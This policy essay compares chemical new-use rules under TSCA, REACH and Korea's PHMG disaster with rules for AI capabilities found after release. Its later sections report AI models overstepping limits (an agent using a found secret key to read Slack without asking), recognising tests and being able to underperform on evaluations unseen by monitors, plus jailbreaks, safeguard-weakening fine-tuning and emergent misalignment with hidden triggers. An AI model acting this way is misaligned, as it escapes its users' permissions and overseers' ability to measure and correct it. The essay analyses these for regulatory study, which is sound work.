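# Chemical new-use rules as a model for regulating AI capabilities discovered after approval

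## What approval settles for a chemical and for an AI model

Chemical new-use rules require a company to notify a regulator before it puts a known chemical to a use that the regulator has singled out. They are one of several tools for handling dangers that appear only after a product is on sale. The others are duties to report new evidence, duties on the businesses that buy and process a chemical, repeat evaluations, and powers to restrict or withdraw the chemical. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. Months after a developer releases a model, someone may discover that it has a dangerous ability that no tester noticed, such as breaking into defended computer networks, or may give it that ability through further training. Whether the chemical tools would help with AI depends first on what approval settles in each field. Approval here means any procedure after which a company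 may lawfully sell or release a product, whether or not an authority formally consents.

South Korea's humidifier disinfectants show how little an approval can settle. *Roots of the Large-Scale Household Humidifier Disinfectant Poisoning Tragedy*, by Park, Zoh and colleagues, traces the regulatory history. In December 1996 a company asked the Korean environment ministry to clear a new antimicrobial polymer, polyhexamethylene guanidine phosphate (PHMG), for use in carpets. The ministry classed it as non-hazardous and exempted it from a hazard assessment. The paper variously dates the approval to 1995, 1996 and 1997. Manufacturers then sold PHMG as a disinfectant for household humidifiers, which blew it into the air people breathed. Between 1994 and 2011 Korean households bought about 10 million units of 41 humidifier disinfectants, made with PHMG and a few other chemicals. By March 2025 the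 ministry had confirmed 5,861 poisonings, 1,335 of them fatal, and nearly all the victims had used a PHMG brand.

At the time, Korean law did not require anyone to submit a new hazard assessment when a chemical's use changed, so the chemical could be moved from carpets to humidifiers without permission. According to Park and colleagues, both the United States and the European Union had such a requirement by 1996. No surviving document records when or how the switch happened.

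The approval itself was unsound. Officials relied entirely on the company's papers, inspected no site, and recorded no analysis of the sample and no test of the polymer, even as a carpet treatment. They also overlooked PHMG's positive charge, although other countries were already refusing this kind of exemption to positively charged polymers. Park and colleagues think a thorough review could have prevented the disaster "to some extent", and that qualified claim seems right. Careful reviewers might well have found that the polymer was toxic, but they were asked about its use in carpets and had no particular reason to study what happens when a child inhales it every night.

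### Three ways an approved product becomes dangerous

The Korean deaths involved both a change of use and a long failure to notice its effects. Those call for different rules, and so does a change in the product itself:

- A new use of an unchanged product. The PHMG in the humidifier was the PHMG in the carpet. Whoever starts a new use knows about it beforehand, so a law can require notice first.
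- New knowledge about an old use. By 2011 Koreans had been putting disinfectant in humidifiers for some 17 years, and what changed that year was what people knew about it. Nobody can give advance notice of a discovery. A law can only oblige people to look, to report what they find, and to reconsider the approval.
- An altered product. A manufacturer changes a formula, or a user retrains a model. The person who makes the change is often not the one who obtained the approval, and the evidence behind the approval may no longer describe what is on the market.

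All three happen with AI models. A business may connect a general chat model to the controls of a power plant, which is a new use. Researchers may get better at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and discover abilities the model already had. A customer may change the model's skills by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

The boundaries are less clear for AI models than for chemicals, because people often discover what a model can do by using it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon could prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic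 then closed both models to all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Amazon prompts are better described as new knowledge than as a new use, because Anthropic had foreseen the use and built safeguards against it, and the prompts showed that those safeguards could fail.

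### How a chemical reaches the market

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals in the United States mainly under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). Anyone who plans to make or import a new chemical for commercial purposes must first send EPA a premanufacture notice. EPA then has 90 days, which it can extend, to judge the risk. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the company has had to wait for EPA's decision before starting. EPA may allow the chemical, restrict it or ban it.

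EPA's review of new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has considerable gaps. A company submits the test data it already has, but TSCA sets no standard tests required before filing, so EPA staff often estimate a new chemical's toxicity from that of similar ones. They consider the uses the company intends and those they can reasonably foresee, so a use that neither anticipates goes unexamined. Chemicals already in commerce when the act took effect never went through this review.

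Two exemptions from the notice matter for AI, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes both. A company that makes small quantities solely for research need not file, but it must assess the health risks from the information it has and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance. A company that wants to try a chemical with a few customers can apply for a test-marketing exemption, which in effect allows a staged release. The company must persuade EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and state the maximum quantity it will make, how many people may receive the chemical, how many may be exposed and how long the trial will last.

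Pesticides face stricter premarket rules than industrial chemicals. Under the federal pesticide law (FIFRA), nobody may sell a pesticide before EPA has registered it. To test an unregistered pesticide, a company needs an experimental use permit, and its application includes the results of any appropriate earlier tests on the target pest, on other plants and animals, and on the environment. A registration covers a product together with its label, which lists the permitted uses. EPA's reviewers examine those uses closely and others hardly at all, but using a pesticide contrary to its label is illegal. Under TSCA, by contrast, once an industrial chemical is on the market, anyone may generally use it in ways that no rule restricts. In this respect, AI models are currently much more like industrial chemicals than pesticides.

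REACH, the European Union's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, shifts the work to companies. Under the slogan "no data, no market", a business that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply standard information on its properties and risks. Registration is not a licence, though. The agency checks that each file is complete but later examines only a share of them for quality, so a company can lawfully sell a substance for years on the basis of a file that no official has read closely. This is uncomfortably close to what happened in Korea, although REACH requires much more documentation from the company.

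### What comes closest to approval for an AI model

No American law requires permission to release an AI model. The nearest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

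Under the order's text, those 30 days run before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and government choose together. Public release would come later still, though popular accounts often describe the 30 days as a preview before public release. The same section rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The scheme is thin compared with a premanufacture notice. The developer need not file, and the order gives the government no power to refuse. The review covers cyber capabilities but not, for instance, help with biological weapons. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 analysis by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, lists further gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may prove too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks.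 One can add the gap that matters most for dangers found late, which is that Section 3 contains no procedure for a model that scored below the threshold in June and turns out in September to belong above it. The section covers only models "under development" and access before release.

The framework might fill that gap, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

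Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain the framework's text. Allen (2026) describes the suit from the plaintiff's side in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July 2026. One of the grounds for withholding that document is the exemption for classified national security information, which seems inconsistent with the August report that it was not classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. As of early November 2026, the public could not read the framework.

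Commentators dispute how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review and that the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the strongest case against the word "voluntary", based on a sequence of events. Ten days after the President disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, news emerged that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center is a think tank hostile to this administration, but the Foundation for American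 Innovation, which is not on its side of politics, also describes an involuntary preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The June controls also ended with conditions attached. DW reported a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the lifting to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. EPA does something similar when it allows one company's chemical on conditions, but it acts under a statute written for the purpose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June directive the first known American use of export control powers of this kind, and a commentator at Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that had no plausible statutory basis. The United States therefore has an informal way to restrict AI models, which officials have shown they can use, but no published rule on when they will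 use it.

The European Union has taken the opposite approach, publishing developers' duties but requiring no official approval before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues compare the AI Act with the American order in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, and note that the Act binds providers of general-purpose models and carries significant penalties. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and can use the EU's 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. As under REACH, the company does the assessment and keeps the file, which the authority may inspect later. The Act also shares REACH's weakness, since a model can be in wide use before anyone outside the company has tested the developer's conclusions.

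### Earlier comparisons and a common vocabulary

Few writers have compared chemical and AI regulation, and those who have mostly focused on market entry. REACH requires companies that register the same substance to share test data and split the cost, largely to reduce animal testing, and American law lets a company charge rivals for using its data. In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) proposed, as a thought experiment, a similar arrangement for well-defined AI applications such as facial recognition. Companies would register their systems, test them under agreed protocols, and pool data and costs. After some years, others might be free to reuse the trained models. Dodds recognized that this suits systems with similar data needs, of which there may be few. General-purpose models, which have since come to dominate the field, fit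 the proposal less well, although agreed test protocols would be even more useful for them.

Stix and colleagues instead addressed models that a company uses internally and may never release. They concluded from the rules on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides that regulators can supervise a product well before it is on sale. They adapted TSCA's cap on the number of people who may receive a test-marketed chemical into a proposed company policy on who may use an unreleased model and for what. The "trusted partners" stage of the June order also resembles test marketing, but it lacks TSCA's requirement that the applicant first show that the trial is safe.

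The most sceptical of these works, Carpenter's (2024) preliminary draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws on drug regulation. Carpenter, a political scientist who has long studied the US Food and Drug Administration, defines approval regulation as a system that requires firms to run experiments on a product before marketing it and lets the regulator veto the product based on the results. By that definition, REACH registration is not approval regulation, TSCA only partly is, and neither the June order nor the AI Act comes close. He argues that the drug model is workable because regulators can identify the product and the firm, observe the experiments, and name in advance most of the things that could go wrong. He doubts that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but says it might in future.

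The terms used in chemical rules that operate after approval translate roughly to AI. A substance corresponds to a model, meaning its trained parameters or "weights", the numbers that determine how it behaves. Exposure corresponds to access, meaning who can reach the model, through which safeguards and with what tools attached. A use corresponds to a capability, though this match is the loosest. People choose uses, whereas a model has a capability whether or not anyone has noticed it, which makes capability rather like toxicity. The comparison is still useful because uses and capabilities can serve the same purpose in a rule. EPA cannot list every injury a chemical might cause, so it lists the uses that would lead to injury. An AI regulator could similarly list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, without having to list every criminal who might misuse it.

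Chemical rules fit AI models poorly in three ways, and the simplest involves copying. Chemical law sets limits by weight, with small quantities allowed for research, a maximum amount for test marketing, and a threshold of one tonne a year under REACH. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so only the limits on users carry over to AI. Even these work only while the developer or a cloud company runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can count the users once anyone can download the weights.

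An approved AI model can also be easier to alter than an approved chemical. Changing a molecule takes a chemist and a plant, and the law treats the result as a new substance that needs its own notice. Changing a model may take only a modest budget and a technique such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Carpenter asks which of these adaptations would count as new products. Reviewers will have too many to examine and will miss the dangerous ones if every adaptation counts, but dangerous ones will escape review if hardly any do. He also notes that a very large number of organisations could deploy models, and that they may have little in common with the laboratories that built them.

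Testing may be the hardest of the three. Chemical laboratories follow shared guidelines, so two of them can run the same test on the same substance and expect comparable results. Carpenter observes that medical specialists needed a century or more to learn most of the ways a drug can do harm and to be able to estimate how likely each one is. He considers the argument that probing a model for weaknesses is more like stress-testing a bank than running a clinical trial, and doesn't need large uniform samples. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product is released, so someone would still have to decide what result counts as a pass.

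The dispute over Fable 5 shows why the lack of a common measure matters. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic maintains that the technique did not do this, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also concedes that the industry has no agreed way to grade the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and that governments therefore have no agreed standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a standard with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves,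 how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The NSA's benchmark cannot serve as a public standard while it remains classified.

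## How dangerous capabilities come to light after a model is released

A released AI model can become more dangerous in six ways, four of which don't change its weights. The table groups all six by the situations described earlier: a new use, new knowledge about an old use, and an altered product.

| Route | What changes | What stays fixed | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompting and sampling | The instructions, and how many answers people choose from | Weights, software, connections | New knowledge |
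| Tools and agent software | The programs that run the model and carry out its commands | Weights | New knowledge, or an altered product if the approval covered the software |
| More computation per answer | How long the model works on a task | Weights and usually software | New knowledge |
| Fine-tuning for a skill | Weights | The model's general design and much of what it already knew | Altered product |
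| Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards | Weights, and so what the model refuses to do | Most of the underlying skills | Altered product |
| New connections | What the model can reach and act on | Weights | New use |

A law could therefore require advance notice for the last three routes, and sometimes for new agent software, but not for better prompting or more computation.

### Gains without further training

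Prompting is the easiest way to uncover a capability after release. Users discover that a model can solve a problem it used to fail if they ask it to plan first, show it a worked example or split the task into steps. They can also use sampling, which means asking for many answers to the same question and keeping the best. Neither method changes the model, so it could have produced the same results on the day of release. The prompts that got Fable 5 past its safeguards in June 2026 are another example of prompting.

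If each of a model's attempts at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a model finds a working attack in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 74% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain from more attempts is usually smaller. But in hacking, a computer can often check whether an attack worked, so the attacker doesn't have to read through the failures.

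Tools and agent software make a bigger difference to what a model can do. On its own, a language model only produces text. Agent software runs it in a loop, carrying out each command the model writes, returning the result and prompting it for the next step. The software may also keep notes for the model or divide a job among many copies of it. A capable model with internet access can get tools beyond those the developer attached at release. OpenAI has described how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in some hacking tests so that agents could find their own tools. This practice contributed to real intrusions in 2026.

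How to classify capabilities discovered through better agent software depends on what the approval covered. If it covered only the weights, the software reveals something about an unchanged product. If it covered a complete system, such as a coding assistant with a fixed set of tools, someone has knowingly altered the product.

More computation per answer also helps, because current models reason before they answer and generally do better when they can reason longer. AISI therefore states a computation budget with its results. In February 2026 it estimated the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the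 word fragments that a model reads and writes. An attacker with more money, or the same money after prices fall, could pay for more tokens and may get more out of the same model.

The best-known attempt to put these gains on one scale is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It reviews published work on five kinds of enhancement: tool use, prompting methods, agent software ("scaffolding"), choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Each kind helps with different tasks, so the paper converts the improvements into a "compute-equivalent gain". If an enhancement lifts a model's score to a level that would otherwise have taken five times as much training computation, the gain is five.

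Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A law that applies only to models above a certain amount of training computation could therefore miss a smaller model that performs like a larger one. Davidson and colleagues also warned that such improvements would be hard to govern because a wide range of people could make them.

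These figures come from existing results on general benchmarks rather than new experiments, so a fivefold gain in arithmetic doesn't show how much hacking ability would improve. Developers have since built many of these techniques, including long reasoning and tool use, into their products before release. That may leave less for outsiders to add, though the results with GPT-6 Astra described below suggest that the setup around a model still matters a good deal.

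### Fine-tuning for skills and against safeguards

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that people can fine-tune a model, which alters its weights, without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer need not know what they are doing or why. With older, single-purpose systems, a company that wanted a new function usually had to build a new system, and a regulator could have asked for a new review then. General-purpose models offer no such natural point for review.

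Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, copy and alter its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker, trying to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture the flag" exercises, where the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

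The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. High is a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI must add safeguards when a model reaches it. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss raised biological capability marginally at most. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

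OpenAI wanted to release the model, so its experiment should be read with some caution, but few attackers could match its staff at this kind of training. I would worry more about time than about motive, because the experiment used the best methods OpenAI had in 2025, whereas people can keep working on downloaded weights for years with better agent software. The comparison with other open-weight models is also weak, because if each developer may go slightly beyond what others have already released, the general level can rise a long way without any single release failing the test. By 2026 AISI was measuring a narrower gap in cyber capability between open-weight models and the leading models than the 6 to 10 months it had found in 2025, although it cautioned that open-weight developers might not replicate the most recent jumps.

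Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, on purpose or by accident. Developers usually protect a hosted model (one that runs on their own or a cloud company's computers) in layers. They train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Fine-tuning can weaken the trained refusals. The other layers may still catch misuse of a hosted model, but a downloaded model does not include them. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless data could make a model refuse less often, so a business may weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

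Removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily make it more skilled, so a test run before release with the safeguards off still measures roughly what a user will find after removing them. But any conclusion that the safeguards keep that skill out of reach no longer holds. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages apply only to the models as OpenAI trained them, not to a version that someone has trained further.

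*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Betley, Tan and colleagues in February 2025, reported a stranger effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. When asked a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a security class. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, which an ordinary test would be unlikely to include.

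*Nature* published an extended version in January 2026, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases in some models. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers had reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to realign such a model. So the damage may be easy to repair if someone notices it. A customer who has fine-tuned a model on code will test whether it writes code, but has little reason to ask for its views on humanity. The fine-tuning has altered the product even if the customer got exactly the skill they wanted.

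### New connections to the outside world

A model that can only answer questions does limited direct damage, but it can do much more if someone gives it an email account, a company's customer database or the controls of a machine. Its weights and skills may not change, so giving it this access is the closest AI equivalent to moving PHMG from carpets to humidifiers.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, provides a mild example. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and safeguards. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. OpenAI built dots on existing capabilities, so the model had a new use rather than a new skill. OpenAI launched this use itself and could update its own documents. If a customer had built the same thing, OpenAI might have known little about it.

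Models can sometimes connect themselves to more systems than they were given. Before release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate the tools. In one task, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret access key in a running service's settings and used the key to read workplace messages on Slack without asking. Serious lapses of this kind were rare. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for them, or 0.063% of tasks, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. They still complicate any rule based on the connections a business says it has made, because a business can truthfully declare that it gave an agent access to a notification service without knowing that the agent also reads the staff's messages.

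### A stronger successor is a different case

News about AI capabilities often concerns a new and better model rather than an old model that turns out to be dangerous. A much-discussed result shows how easily the two are confused. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken through Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated company network on which AISI tests hacking. AISI had deliberately left a way in for attackers in earlier ranges, but it planted no such weakness in Zero Energy.

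The institute spent five months designing and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes. The results were lopsided:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
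| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had the developer's cyber safeguards switched off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions favoured the attacker, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with either product.

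On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High in its framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model met that threshold and released it two days later with additional safeguards. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before it went on sale, and OpenAI also rated that model Critical when it launched later that month.

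Neither model, then, showed a level of danger in December that its developer had missed. AISI's result supported ratings that OpenAI had already published. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model in the test, failed every time, so the jump came with the new models and not from a better way of using the old one. Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, also support this conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company's report, says that average success on long attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. A successor is a new product, so whatever review applies to new products can cover it.

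GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when AISI published its results, which came from a test that the developer had not designed. In this case the results agreed with the rating, but a rule for late discoveries also has to work when outside evidence shows that a rating was wrong.

Some updates make a model more capable but keep its name, which places them between the old model and a successor. In April 2026 AISI reported testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A later version sold under the same name finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved an industrial control range in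 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If two versions were equally good and each succeeded about 45% of the time, their results over ten attempts would still differ by three or more in roughly one comparison out of four. The industrial range is better evidence of a real change, and anyone who had approved "Claude Mythos Preview" based on the first version would have relied on an outdated description of the product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill emerging increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer could therefore unintentionally raise a model's hacking ability with an update meant to help it write better software.

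### Why testers miss capabilities before release

Testers have limited time, and a model's score depends heavily on how hard they try. OpenAI therefore calls its capability tests a "lower bound". It says others might get more out of GPT-6 Astra than it did through further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different agent software.

Two sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra produced very different results. Irregular tested it on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave the model up to 64 helper agents and its "Ultra" reasoning setting. They supervised for safety and were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections,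 so they told the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. Someone who had seen only Irregular's result would have thought the model much less dangerous, though effort may not explain all of the difference, because the two teams had different targets.

The length of a test can decide its outcome. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least six of the eleven successful runs as failures. Outside testers often have only days with a model, while users have no such limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before release, and AISI did not finish some of its planned tests of how well others could monitor the model.

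Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, with 80% as the warning line. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but many of its wrong answers were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere in between, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. For the most dangerous biological skills, OpenAI instead tests a "helpful-only" version that it has trained not to refuse, but outsiders who have only the public product cannot do the same.

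Tests also cover few of the things a general-purpose model can do. Wang and colleagues contrast such models with systems built for one task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, where the developer knows what success means and can compare predictions with known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with questions that are little like the ones people later ask it.

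The gap is especially wide in biology, because safe tests can only approximate the dangerous task. OpenAI used four such tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical in biology. One required the model to predict how altering a well-studied human protein would change its function. It scored 0.40, below the 0.60 threshold that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, though OpenAI acknowledges that setting a threshold was difficult for three of them. These results are decent evidence against a very large leap in ability, but they cannot rule out a dangerous skill that none of the tests involves.

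Even a good test becomes less informative as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. A perfect score can't show how much more the model can do. It may also overstate the model's ability, because in one case the model failed with the flaw it was given and then succeeded by recalling a different, published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The model also did well on that set, and found two previously unknown flaws while working on it.

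Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 made such remarks in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Because of Astra's remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks from its employees, Astra wrote that it suspected a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

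A model's recognition that it is being tested mainly undermines tests of conduct, which measure what the model chooses to do. It would also undermine tests of capability if the model deliberately did badly. GPT-6 Astra can do this when told to, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported the model hiding a dangerous skill on its own initiative, and its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. In hacking, a working attack proves the skill whether or not the model believed it was being tested. A low score is weaker evidence that a skill is absent, and OpenAI relied on low scores when it decided not to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical in biology.

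## How the significant new use rule works

EPA's reviewers, like the people who test AI models, can miss a danger they did not think to look for. A significant new use rule lets EPA decide in advance which new uses of a chemical would require another review. Anyone who plans to make, import or process the chemical for one of those uses must first notify EPA and wait for its decision.

### From the proposal to the decision

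Section 5(a)(2) of TSCA, in the U.S. Code, requires EPA to consider "all relevant factors" before it designates a significant new use. Congress listed four that EPA must always weigh:

- the volume of the chemical that companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the type or form of exposure, for people or the environment
- how far the use increases the size and duration of that exposure
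- the ways in which companies will probably make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical

All four concern exposure rather than toxicity. EPA also considers toxicity, as it explains in *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-2)*, a proposal from April 2026. But it does not have to show that the new use would hurt anyone, because issuing a rule "is not a risk determination itself". That makes a new-use rule much easier to justify than a ban. Without knowing what PHMG does to a child's lungs, Korean officials could have seen that blowing it into bedroom air every night changed the form of exposure and prolonged it.

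EPA first publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments, then issues a final one. It can designate a use as new only if nobody was already engaged in it on the day the proposal was published. EPA lost an important court case in 2024 over the requirement that a use not already be under way. In a final rule covering 35 chemicals, EPA (2025) explains that with a later cut-off, a company could defeat a rule by rushing to start the use while officials were still reading comments. A company that starts after the proposal is published must stop when the final rule takes effect, file a notice and wait like any other company.

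The company must file its significant new use notice at least 90 days before it begins the new use. As with a premanufacture notice, it submits the information it already has and usually does not have to run new tests, though EPA warns that a notice without test data is more likely to lead to restrictions. EPA estimates the total cost at about $45,000 for a large business, including a $37,000 fee, and $14,500 for a small one.

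EPA then has 90 days, which it can extend to 180, to make one of five findings. It cannot consider costs when it judges the risk.

| Finding about the new use | What EPA must do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| It presents an unreasonable risk | Issue an order, or propose a restriction that takes effect on publication | Only what the order or restriction permits |
| EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order that limits or bans the activity | Begin only in compliance with the order |
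| EPA has too little information, and the use may present an unreasonable risk | Same | Same |
| Companies will make large quantities, and substantial release or human exposure is likely | Same | Same |
| It is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish a statement of the finding | Begin at once |

If EPA misses the deadline, it must normally refund the fee, but the company still has to wait. EPA (2024) explains that until 2016, a company could go ahead when the review period ran out unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk. The wait can now be long. Premanufacture reviews, which run on the same timetable, often take years, as Ninth Circuit judges remarked in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

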